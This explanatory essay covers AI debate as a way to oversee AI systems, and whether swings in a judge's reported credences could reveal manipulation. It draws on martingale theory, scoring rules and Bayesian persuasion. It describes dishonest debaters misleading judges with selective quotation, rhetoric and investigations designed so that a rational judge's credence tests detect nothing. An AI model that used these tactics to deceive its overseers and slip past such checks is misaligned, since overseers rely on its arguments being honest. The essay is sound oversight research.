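# Do swings in a judge's beliefs reveal manipulation in AI debate?

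## What is an AI debate, and why record the judge's beliefs?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which made the better case. The judge is usually a person, though researchers also use AI models. In many experiments, the judge also states, round by round, how probable each answer seems. These estimates show how the judge's beliefs changed before the verdict.

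In some of these records, the judge's beliefs move steadily toward one answer, while in others they swing back and forth. Probability theory limits how much an ideal reasoner's beliefs can swing, so excessive swings might help identify speakers who win by manipulating the judge. Whether this works depends on the purpose of debate, how honestly judges report their beliefs, and what counts as manipulation.

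### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI, to address a limit on training by human feedback. People can train a system on tasks they could not perform themselves (a robot's backflip is one of their examples), but only if they can recognise a good performance, and for sufficiently complicated tasks they can't.

In a debate, both agents see a question and state an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and a human then picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The agents train by self-play, as Go programs do, and improve by trying to beat each other.

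Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The hope is that nobody needs to list every consideration for and against each place. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but if both debaters are strong, the single path they choose through it is evidence about the rest.

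Complexity theory offers a formal analogue of this hope. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can settle problems in the class NP by checking one system's answer. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. A small experiment also gave some support. A neural network shown six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the network picked the true label 88.9% of the time.

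With human judges, debate depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, liars lose and training pushes both agents toward honesty. Irving and colleagues, who make the claim, treat it as an empirical question and list reasons to doubt it. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and rewarding a powerful system for being convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. The researchers hope that between well-matched agents, being convincing will come to mean finding the point the other side missed rather than "misleading salesmanship."

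Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier of the judge's tendencies. Judges who correct a bias once someone points it out get better answers than they could have reached alone, but if they enjoy having the bias confirmed, debaters learn to confirm it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes evidence of debate going wrong in earlier OpenAI studies with human participants, where dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or tangled arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

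### Consultancy

To learn whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a protocol they call consultancy, in which a single expert talks with the judge and argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They describe it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of tuning chatbots on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from answers that merely sound true, this training rewards sounding true. Consultancy deliberately creates the same risk by telling the expert to mislead the judge whenever the assigned answer is wrong.

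The questions were about science fiction stories that the experts could read and the judge could not. Each debater had 750 characters a turn and could use up to 250 of them for verbatim quotations, which were marked so the judge knew they were genuine. The consultant had twice both limits, so the maximum the judge had to read per round was the same in both formats. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

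Michael and colleagues assigned the sides in their debates too. In the 2018 proposal, the agents pick their own answers and may agree. When sides are assigned, every debate has someone arguing for a false answer, so the design itself puts some pressure on the judge to believe the wrong answer.

### Credences and trajectories

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a judge gives to an answer. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their credence before the first speech and at every turn after it. The stories were fiction and the judges hadn't read them, so 91% of debates began with a credence between 0.45 and 0.55.

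Judges can report any number, so they need an incentive to report the one they believe, which a proper scoring rule provides. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which a forecaster's expected score is highest only when the forecast matches the forecaster's real belief. The paper traces the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the base-2 logarithm of the credence that the judge gave to the correct answer.

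Suppose a judge privately thinks that answer A has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 0.7 earns log₂ 0.7 = −0.51 if A is right and log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 if it is wrong. The expected score is

0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.74) = −0.88.

A judge who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 scores either −0.15 or −3.32, for an expected score of −1.10. That is worse than the −1 the judge would get by reporting 0.5. Understating the belief as 0.6 also lowers the expected score, from −0.88 to −0.91. In general, a judge who believes q and reports r expects a score of q log₂ r + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r), which is highest only when r = q.

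Michael and colleagues also deducted 0.05 from a judge's score for every extra round, so that judges would stop once they expected to gain too little from another round. They ranked judges on a leaderboard by average score and paid them by the hour, regardless of score.

The formula counts only the judge's final credence, so it gives judges a strict incentive to report honestly only at the end of the debate. A judge who has decided to continue loses no points by misreporting before then, and the debaters can see each number as it comes in. The judge could therefore understate a growing conviction to get more evidence from the side that is ahead. Nothing suggests that this was common.

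The judge's belief trajectory is the whole sequence of reports, from before the first speech to the verdict. It contains more information than a before-and-after measurement. If one judge's credence in an answer goes 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and another's goes 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, a before-and-after measurement would not distinguish them, because both rose by 0.3. But the second judge's credence moved by a total of 1.7 and made two swings, which are large changes that reverse the direction of the previous change.

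Studies of manipulation often measure only how far a belief moved. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbot tactics, uses the shift in a user's belief as a measurable effect of manipulation. That makes sense when the researchers have built the chatbot to pursue a hidden aim. In a debate, nobody knows beforehand which speech is manipulative, and good arguments shift beliefs too.

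### Falsehood, selective truth, rhetoric and manipulation

Suppose a debate is about whether the captain in a story knew that the ship was leaking, and the captain did know. The debater who argues that the captain didn't know has several ways to win.

A debater can mislead the judge by stating a falsehood, for instance that the captain was asleep when the engineer reported the leak. The opponent can refute this with a quotation. A debater can also mislead with an accurate quotation, such as the captain telling the crew that the ship is sound, by leaving out the later page on which the captain admits to having lied. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example of this tactic, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

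The debater can also sound certain and call the other side desperate, without adding anything about the story. This is rhetoric, meaning features of a speech that move a real judge but would not move an ideal one. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. The two rates are equivalent, so any difference the wording makes is due to rhetoric.

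Information is what would change the credence of an ideal judge, who reasons perfectly about probabilities and knows how the speakers choose what to say. The second condition matters because debaters can choose which truths to tell. A judge who takes the captain's reassurance at face value will change their credence a lot, but one who knows that the debater searched the whole story for the most helpful line will ask whether this was really the best one available, and will change their credence less, or even in the opposite direction.

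Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions along four axes, and each gives trouble.

- **Incentives.** Does training reward the system for changing what people believe or do? Every debater has this incentive by design, the honest one included, so it cannot tell them apart.
- **Intent.** Is the influence part of something like a plan? Researchers have no agreed way to measure this in an AI system. But a definition that ignores intent takes in accidents, such as a harmful trick that a system stumbles on once while exploring.
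- **Covertness.** Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? Carroll and colleagues think this is probably necessary. Someone who notices the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, they argue, and someone who notices and does not accept it has been coerced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has awkward cases for this view: nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure happen in plain sight, and people call them manipulation anyway.
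- **Harm.** Is the person worse off? That requires a view of what they would otherwise have believed, and of which changes are bad. In a debate with a known answer, a wrong verdict is an obvious harm. Yet a debater can also bluster a judge into the right answer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the field has neither an agreed definition of manipulation nor reliable tools for measuring it. Some definitions also fit debate badly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, but a debate judge knows that each speaker wants to win, so a speaker could hide only its methods.

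For a debate judge, the workable definition of manipulation is influence that exploits flaws in the judge's reasoning or misleads the judge, whether or not each statement is true. Quoting the captain's reassurance without the confession is manipulation by this definition. Rhetoric is not always manipulation. For example, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may move people who learn nothing new from them, but few would call a health warning manipulative for that reason alone. So even a perfect detector of rhetoric would not quite be a detector of manipulation.

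### The conjecture

When experimenters know the right answer, they can look for bad influence directly. Michael and colleagues used a dataset with known answers, so they could go back over the debates that judges got wrong and tag the causes by hand. In 8% of these debates the judge had fallen for rhetoric and style, and in 8% the judge had ended the debate immediately after switching sides.

Overseers who use debate in practice will have no such list. Irving and Askell say debate is meant for problems with "no other source of truth," since one could train the system directly on such a source if it existed. For the same reason, they would like ways to tell good judges from bad without knowing the answers. A warning sign computed from the judge's credences would meet that requirement, and collecting them would take almost no effort.

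Economists have built a test of this kind for a different purpose. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) imagine an observer following Abigail's beliefs about whether the Republicans will win the next US presidential election. She starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78% after two revelations, and falls to 44% after an economic forecast. Someone who keeps changing her mind by large amounts without growing more confident is probably not weighing evidence correctly. They call the approach "agnostic" because the observer can assess the changes in Abigail's beliefs without knowing what the right probability was at any point.

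Carried over to debate, the idea becomes a conjecture in two steps.

The first is that an ideal judge's credence is a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next credence, given everything the judge knows now, equals the present credence. If a judge at 0.5 expected to be at 0.7 on average after the next speech, the judge would already have reason to move to 0.7. An ideal judge can expect its credence to change, but can't predict the direction. Large movements must therefore come, on average, with a matching gain in certainty.

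The second step is to infer that large swings in a real judge's credence indicate rhetoric. A natural explanation is that when two skilled speakers take turns arguing opposite sides, a judge who responds to performance will drift toward whoever spoke last. The judge's credence then goes back and forth without the judge becoming more certain, which, according to the first step, is rare for an ideal reasoner.

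In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, "the model is not working." They suggested checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. They took such swings as a sign that the debate had failed to converge and did not infer that anyone had manipulated the judge.

That further inference is the weakest part of the conjecture. Excess movement is evidence that a judge is not reasoning ideally, but Augenblick and Rabin show that it can come from ordinary errors, such as giving too little weight to earlier beliefs or too much to the latest signal. A judge can make either error without a persuader. A judge can also reverse position without making an error. In the vacation debate, the judge leaned toward Bali, then back to Alaska, then to Bali again, each time because of a relevant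 fact about passports or the weather.

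## How much can an ideal judge's belief move?

Before reading anything into a judge's swings, an overseer needs to know how large and how frequent an ideal judge's swings can be.

### The martingale property

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Let X equal 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right. An ideal judge's credence in A, p, is the expected value of X given everything the judge has heard so far (the history). After the next speech, the judge's credence becomes p′, the expected value of X given the history and that speech.

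The law of iterated expectations is a basic rule of probability. Averaging a better-informed expectation over everything one might learn gives back the less-informed expectation. So

E[p′ | history] = E[ E[X | history and next speech] | history ] = E[X | history] = p.

For example, suppose the judge's credence in A is 0.6 and the debater for A is about to speak. The judge knows that this debater finds a supporting quotation 80% of the time when A is right and 30% of the time when A is wrong. The chance of hearing a quotation is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the judge's credence rises to 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 if a quotation appears and falls to 0.12/0.40 = 0.3 if none does. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the judge's starting credence.

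When the debater fails to find a quotation, the judge's credence in A falls, even though nobody has said anything against A. The judge knew that the debater would produce a quotation if possible, so its absence is evidence against A. For the same reason, a debater cannot raise the judge's credence on average just by taking a turn.

The martingale property also limits the chance of a large rise. A judge with credence p can have at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher credence q, because a greater chance would push the expected future credence above p. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states this as a rule of thumb in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, writing that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

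### Movement and uncertainty

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence along a trajectory. Uncertainty at credence p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the judge is certain either way. Augenblick and Rabin show that over any stretch of an ideal judge's trajectory, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single speech,

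(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The left side is the excess movement for that speech. On the right side, 2p − 1 is known before the speech and p − p′ averages zero by the martingale property, so their product also averages zero. Adding up the excess movement from every speech gives the result for the whole debate.

In the quotation example, the judge's belief moves by 0.2 with probability 0.6 and by 0.3 with probability 0.4, so the expected movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.16 or 0.21, with an expected value of 0.18, so it also falls by 0.06 on average. Movement and the fall in uncertainty needn't be equal in each case. If the quotation appears, uncertainty falls by more than the movement (0.08 against 0.04), and if it doesn't, uncertainty falls by less (0.03 against 0.09).

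In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability that both land heads. That probability starts at 1/4.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 |

Each row has probability 1/4, so the expected movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4, because the person always ends up certain. Any other way of learning the answer from a starting credence of 1/4 has the same expected movement, however many steps it takes. Augenblick and Rabin credit earlier appearances of this equality, including a footnote in a 1977 paper by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, but believe they are the first to use it as a test of rationality.

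If an ideal judge's belief starts at 0.5, its expected movement over the debate is at most 0.25. The expected movement is lower if the judge may still be in doubt at the end.

The changes in credence must be squared before they are added. Suppose a judge's credence starts at 0.5 and goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. This takes 2,500 steps on average, so the credence travels an average total distance of 25. As the steps get smaller, that distance grows without limit. The sum of squares averages 0.25 whatever the step size (in this example, 2,500 × 0.0001). Total distance, the simplest measure of how much a judge wavered, is therefore useless for this purpose.

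Other pairs of measures also match. For example, if Shannon entropy replaces p(1 − p) as the measure of uncertainty, the matching measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive credences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But the limit on movement applies only if the judge is reporting a probability. A rational judge estimating an open-ended quantity, such as next year's inflation, can alternate between two values indefinitely, as long as each estimate leaves a small chance of a very different result.

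### How surprising is one swinging trajectory?

Consider a judge whose credence in A goes 0.50, 0.80, 0.30, 0.75, 0.40 over four speeches. The movement is

0.30² + 0.50² + 0.45² + 0.35² = 0.665,

while uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The judge has moved more than 66 times as much as the gain in certainty would justify on average.

This trajectory alone is poor evidence that the judge is irrational. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 0.25 can reach 0.665 with probability up to 0.25/0.665, or about 38%.

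Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a belief that starts at 0.5 must move in a single trajectory to reject rationality with 95% confidence. They give several cutoffs, each relying on a more demanding argument than the one before. The last column shows how many speeches it would take to exceed each cutoff if the judge's belief went from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.2, then back to 0.8, and so on.

| Cutoff | Basis | Speeches needed |
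|---|---|---|
| 5 | Markov's inequality | 15 |
| 2.69 | A limit on the variance of movement | 9 |
| 2.07 | A longer proof | 7 |
| 1.31 | A conjecture from numerical calculations | 5 |

The cutoffs assume that the judge eventually learns the answer. They remain valid if the debate ends in doubt, since learning the answer afterwards could only add movement. They are high because they cover every way evidence might arrive, including very strange ones. Augenblick and Rabin also simulated an ordinary case, in which a person receives a long series of independent hints, each pointing to the right answer three-quarters of the time. The 5% cutoff in that case was about 0.653, so the example judge, at 0.665, would just exceed it. An overseer could use this lower cutoff only if they knew that debates supply evidence in this way.

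No such cutoff exists for too little movement. Suppose a judge is waiting to see whether the opponent can find a flaw in an argument, and becomes slightly more confident after each round without one. Half of the time, this judge can go from 0.5 to certainty in many tiny steps, with almost no movement. In the other half, the opponent finds a flaw and the judge's credence drops all at once.

Measured movement also depends on how often judges report. If the example judge reports only after each pair of speeches, the trajectory becomes 0.50, 0.30, 0.40 and the movement falls from 0.665 to 0.05. The test remains valid because the martingale property still holds for an ideal judge, but it can no longer detect swings within a round. The test also remains valid when judges choose when to end the debate, provided they base that decision on what they have heard so far.

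Pooling many debates gives a much stronger test. Augenblick and Rabin's main test is whether the average excess movement, over many changes in credence, differs from zero by more than chance would explain. They recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, and an ideal judge would need at least a dozen debates on average to reach that. They also report the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, where 1.2 means 20% more movement than expected. They apply both measures to forecasters and betting markets.

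### Counting swings

Movement combines the size and number of changes. An overseer could instead choose two levels, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and count how many times the judge's credence crosses from one to the other.

Suppose the judge's credence is 0.3, and let r be the probability that it reaches 0.7 before the debate ends. We follow the credence until it reaches 0.7 or the debate ends, whichever comes first. The optional stopping theorem extends the martingale property to stopping points of this kind, so the expected credence at that moment is still 0.3. This expectation is at least 0.7 × r, because the credence is 0.7 or higher with probability r and is never negative. So r is at most 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, or about 43%. The same argument applied to answer B gives the same limit for the fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Four full crossings in a row therefore have a probability of at most (3/7)⁴, or about 3.4%.

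Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, proves a more general result that does not need fixed levels. When n is even, the highest possible probability of n alternating changes, each of size α or more, is ((1 − α)/(1 + α))ⁿ. The figures below are for sequences that begin with a rise, but the limits are the same for those that begin with a fall.

| Size of each change | 2 changes | 4 changes | 6 changes | 8 changes |
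|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.2 | 44% | 20% | 8.8% | 3.9% |
| at least 0.4 | 18% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| at least 0.6 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Small swings are weak evidence that a judge isn't ideal unless there are many of them, but even two changes of 0.6 would be unusual for an ideal judge. The example judge made four alternating changes of at least 0.3. The probability of an ideal judge doing this is at most 8.4%, compared with the limit of 38% from Markov's inequality, but this is still above the usual 5% threshold.

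Reversals make a trajectory more improbable than steady change does. A judge who starts at 0.5 has at most a 62.5% chance of reaching 0.8, and passing through 0.6 and 0.7 on the way does not lower that limit. If the judge instead has to reach 0.9, fall to 0.2 and then climb to 0.8, the limit is 5/9 × 1/8 × 1/4, or 1.7%. But an overseer should not calculate such limits from levels chosen after seeing the trajectory, because almost any detailed path looks unlikely in hindsight. Choosing the levels afterward would give the example judge a limit of 3.0% instead of 8.4%.

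Davis also shows that an ideal judge can reach these limits. Suppose the judge believes that a debater with the right answer always gives a strong speech, while a debater with the wrong answer does so only 18% of the time and otherwise collapses. If the judge's credence in A is 0.3, a strong speech for A raises it to 0.7, and a collapse by A's debater lowers it to 0. If the credence is 0.7, a strong speech for B lowers it to 0.3, and a collapse by B's debater raises it to 1. If the judge is right about the debaters, each speech has a 4/7 chance of settling the question, so most debates end quickly, but in a few the judge's credence swings for a long time. Debates last 1.75 speeches on average, and the expected movement per speech is 0.12, so the expected total is 0.21, which equals 0.3 × 0.7, as the movement identity requires.

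The crossing argument is a version of the upcrossing inequalities, which mathematicians proved in the 1950s and 1960s. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2014) applies them to changes of mind. Joseph Doob's inequality limits the average number of upward crossings. For a credence crossing from 0.3 to 0.7, that average is at most 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, however long the debate. Lester Dubins's inequality limits the probability of k upward crossings, here to (3/7)ᵏ. It covers any martingale that stays above zero, even one that can rise without limit, so it does not limit the probability of the downward crossings in between. A credence also cannot go above 1, which makes those downward crossings improbable too and gives Davis's stronger limit.

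Leike and Hutter also show that the expected number of alternating changes of size α or more is at most 1/α. These results all allow endless small swings, and Leike and Hutter construct martingales that, with high probability, oscillate forever by ever smaller amounts.

The limits also apply to slow changes of mind outside debates. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay considers someone who expects to go back and forth between 20% and 30% a few times a week for a year. Each rise from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most 2/3, and each fall back to 20% has a probability of at most 7/8, so ten round trips have a probability of at most 0.5%.

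### Other tests of the same property

The excess-movement test is one of a large family. For an ideal judge,

E[f(history) × (p′ − p)] = 0,

where f is any quantity that an observer can calculate before the next speech. Each choice of f tests for a different way in which the next change might be predictable.

**Drift.** If f is always 1, the test checks whether credences rise or fall on average. For instance, it can detect a judge who leans toward the first-listed answer.

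**Reversion to 1/2.** If f is 1 − 2p, the average is the excess movement. It is positive when judges tend to return toward 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty. When p is exactly 0.5, f is zero, so the judge's next move adds nothing to the average. In the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, most judges started very close to 0.5. If the first speech had moved all of these judges to 0.9, it would have added almost nothing to their excess movement.

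**Autocorrelation.** If f is the previous change in credence, the test checks whether changes tend to continue or reverse. A negative average means that judges tend to reverse their most recent change.

**Speaker-following.** If f is +1 when the next speaker argues for A and −1 when the next speaker argues for B, the average measures how far judges move toward whoever speaks. If A's debater spoke first in the example trajectory and the two then alternated, every change was toward the speaker, by an average of 0.4. The size of each change matters as well as its direction. In the quotation example, the ideal judge moves toward the speaker by 0.2 60% of the time and away by 0.3 the other 40%, so the average is zero even though most changes are toward the speaker.

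Speaker-following can be large even when excess movement is small. A judge who alternates between 0.5 and 0.6 for four speeches moves 0.1 toward every speaker, but the total excess movement is only 0.04, far too little to stand out in a single debate. The speaker-following test is a more direct test of the conjecture that judges follow performances, though it requires the judge to report a belief after each speech, not just after both sides have spoken.

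Another test is to regress the change in credence on the current credence. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this test to measure whether language models become entrenched in their first opinions.

No single choice of f is best at detecting every kind of error. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who received a series of hints and overweighted each one by raising its likelihood ratio (how much more probable the hint is under one answer than under the other) to the power 1.2. With 100 trajectories, the excess-movement test detected this error 62% of the time and the autocorrelation test 14% of the time. They also simulated people who updated perfectly but started with a belief of 0.6 when 0.5 was correct. The drift test detected that error 52% of the time, while the excess-movement test detected it 6% of the time, which is about the rate of false alarms.

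Random reporting errors affect these tests differently. If a judge reports credences with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors add 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to expected excess movement per speech. They also create false reversals, because an error that raises one report usually disappears by the next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both the regression and the movement test to AI agents, corrects the regression by replacing some of the information in the agent's current, noisy belief with its previous belief. The speaker-following test needs no such correction if the errors are unrelated to who speaks next.

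### When the right answer is known

In experiments with known answers, researchers can compare movement with a gain in accuracy instead of a gain in certainty. The judge's squared error is (X − p)², where X is again 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right. Write the error before a speech as

X − p = (X − p′) + (p′ − p).

Squaring both sides gives the squared error after the speech, the squared change in credence, and a cross term, 2(X − p′)(p′ − p). For an ideal judge, the expected value of X − p′ is zero given everything heard up to and including the speech, so the cross term averages zero. Therefore

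E[(X − p)²] − E[(X − p′)²] = E[(p′ − p)²].

An ideal judge's expected squared error falls by exactly the expected movement. If movement exceeds the fall in squared error, judges are on average changing their beliefs more than the evidence warrants.

This version can detect mistakes that the certainty version misses. Suppose judges start at 0.5 and one speech moves each of them to 0.9 on one of the two answers, but only 70% move toward the right one. Movement is 0.16. Uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, so there is no excess movement. But the average squared error after the speech is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as before, so the judges have become more confident but no more accurate by this measure.

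Known answers can also mislead, because an ideal judge's credence drifts within the debates in which A is right, even though it has no average drift across all debates. In the quotation example, if A is right, the quotation appears 80% of the time and the expected next credence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, up from 0.60. If A is wrong, the expected next credence is 0.45. In general, the expected rise when A is right is the expected movement divided by p, and the expected fall when A is wrong is the expected movement divided by 1 − p. Carlsmith makes the same point informally, saying that people should generally expect to update toward the truth.

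So if a researcher sorts debates by the right answer and finds predictable changes, that does not show a bias. The same is true of sorting by the final verdict or examining only the debates that judges got wrong, because f has to come from the history, which includes neither the truth nor the verdict.

### What the tests assume

The martingale property holds for averages taken under the judge's own probabilities, but a researcher averages over debates that actually happened. The two averages agree only if the judge's starting credence and assumptions about how debaters behave are both correct. When a judge fails a test of the property, the judge may have reasoned badly from the evidence or reasoned perfectly from false assumptions. Economists call this a joint-hypothesis problem.

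Experimenters can largely control the starting credence by randomizing which answer is listed first. A judge who knows nothing else about the question should then start at 0.5. The judge's beliefs about the debaters are harder to control. The earlier judge, who starts at 0.6, thinks that a debater for a wrong answer finds a supporting quotation 30% of the time. If the debater is more skilled and finds one 70% of the time, the quotation appears in 76% of debates, and the judge's average next credence is 0.76 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.68. The judge follows Bayes' rule exactly, but their credence still moves toward the speaker's answer by 0.08 on average.

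The judge would not expect this. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024), a theoretical paper on how researchers learn, explains that someone with a wrong model expects their own beliefs to satisfy the martingale property, while an outsider who starts from the same beliefs but uses the information correctly expects that person's beliefs to violate it.

Too little trust also causes violations of the martingale property. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who receive accurate information about how their evidence arises but don't fully believe it. In the model, every violation takes one of three forms: beliefs drift toward a particular answer, extreme starting beliefs become more extreme, or extreme starting beliefs become more moderate. A judge suspicious of both debaters could therefore fail a test in either direction.

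In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) argues that if we don't assume a person's model is correct, the only remaining requirement is absolute continuity, meaning that a person who gives something zero probability at the start can never give it a positive probability later. A debate judge who starts at 0.5 meets this requirement whatever happens next. In *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi finds that when there are finitely many possible answers and the person rules none of them out, Bayesian updating places essentially no restriction on later beliefs. Later beliefs have to average out to the starting belief, which is called the martingale property, only if the person's model is correct. *Martingale Score* cites the 2021 paper for the claim that this property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but Molavi's argument implies that the claim is true only for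 people with correct models.

The judge who reached Davis's limit thought that a debater with the wrong answer would collapse 82% of the time. Suppose both debaters are instead AI systems that always give a strong speech, whichever side they are on. The judge's belief then swings between 0.3 and 0.7 for as long as the debate lasts, even though the judge applies Bayes' rule correctly each time. Enough of these swings would show that something was wrong, but the error would be in the judge's beliefs about the debaters.

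## Would manipulation show up in an ideal judge's beliefs?

The limits on an ideal judge's swings come from how the judge reasons, so they hold whether or not the speakers are honest. In the quotation example, a debater with the wrong answer found a supporting quotation 30% of the time. Some of those quotations could be fair evidence that happens to point the wrong way, and others could be taken out of context to mislead. The mix doesn't affect the probabilities of the judge's credence going to 0.8 or 0.3, because the calculation uses only how often a quotation appears for right answers and for wrong ones.

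An ideal judge corrects for a debater's known tendency to lie. If the debater would make the same claim whether or not it was true, the claim doesn't change the judge's credence. If the debater lies only some of the time, the claim does change the credence, but the judge allows for the possibility of a lie when deciding how much. A lie can still leave the judge with the wrong answer in a particular debate, but no liar can push the credence in a direction the judge could have predicted.

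### The prosecutor

The standard example of influence over a rational judge comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, starts with a credence of 0.3 in guilt, and convicts if that credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and is required by law to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

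With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation settled the question, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The probability of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge's credence rises to exactly 0.5 and the judge convicts. Any other result proves innocence, and the credence falls to 0. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

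The expected movement is

0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06.

Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and ends at either 0.25 or 0, with an expected value of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Its expected fall is therefore 0.06, the same as the expected movement, so there is no excess movement. The judge's expected squared error also falls by 0.06, so the test that uses known answers detects nothing either.

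Yet the investigation doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right 70% of the time. After the investigation, the judge is right in all of the acquittals (40% of cases) and half of the convictions (another 30%), which is still 70%. The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from zero to 60% without any lie or any mistake in the judge's reasoning.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the martingale property is the only restriction on what a persuader in this position can do. For any distribution of credences that averages to the starting credence, some investigation will produce it. A judge who starts at 0.3 can therefore reach 0.5 at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time, and the prosecutor achieves this maximum. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor could not do better with any other form of communication.

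Sorting the trials by verdict would again mislead an overseer. Excess movement is 0.08 in each conviction and −0.12 in each acquittal, and only the average over all trials is zero.

Whether this is manipulation is debatable. The judge reasons perfectly and knows the prosecutor's motives, so the prosecutor exploits no flaw. But the prosecutor deliberately picked an investigation that makes many innocent people look guilty. The judge's credences can't settle the question, because they would be exactly the same if a neutral investigator had only this one imperfect test.

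### A credulous judge

Now consider a judge who forgets that debaters choose what to say. This judge treats each speech as neutral evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the speaker's answer. The judge starts at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. A's debater speaks, and the odds go to 3 to 1. B's debater speaks, and they go back to 1 to 1. Over four speeches the credence in A runs

0.50, 0.75, 0.50, 0.75, 0.50.

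The movement is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and uncertainty doesn't fall. This can happen even if every statement is true. In the debate about the captain, one debater could accurately quote the captain's reassurances and the other the engineer's warnings, and the judge's belief would swing each time.

A single debate in which the judge makes four alternating changes of 0.25 proves little, because by Davis's formula an ideal judge could do this up to 13% of the time. The chance of an ideal judge doing this in two independent debates is at most 1.7%, so the pattern would soon stand out if it were typical.

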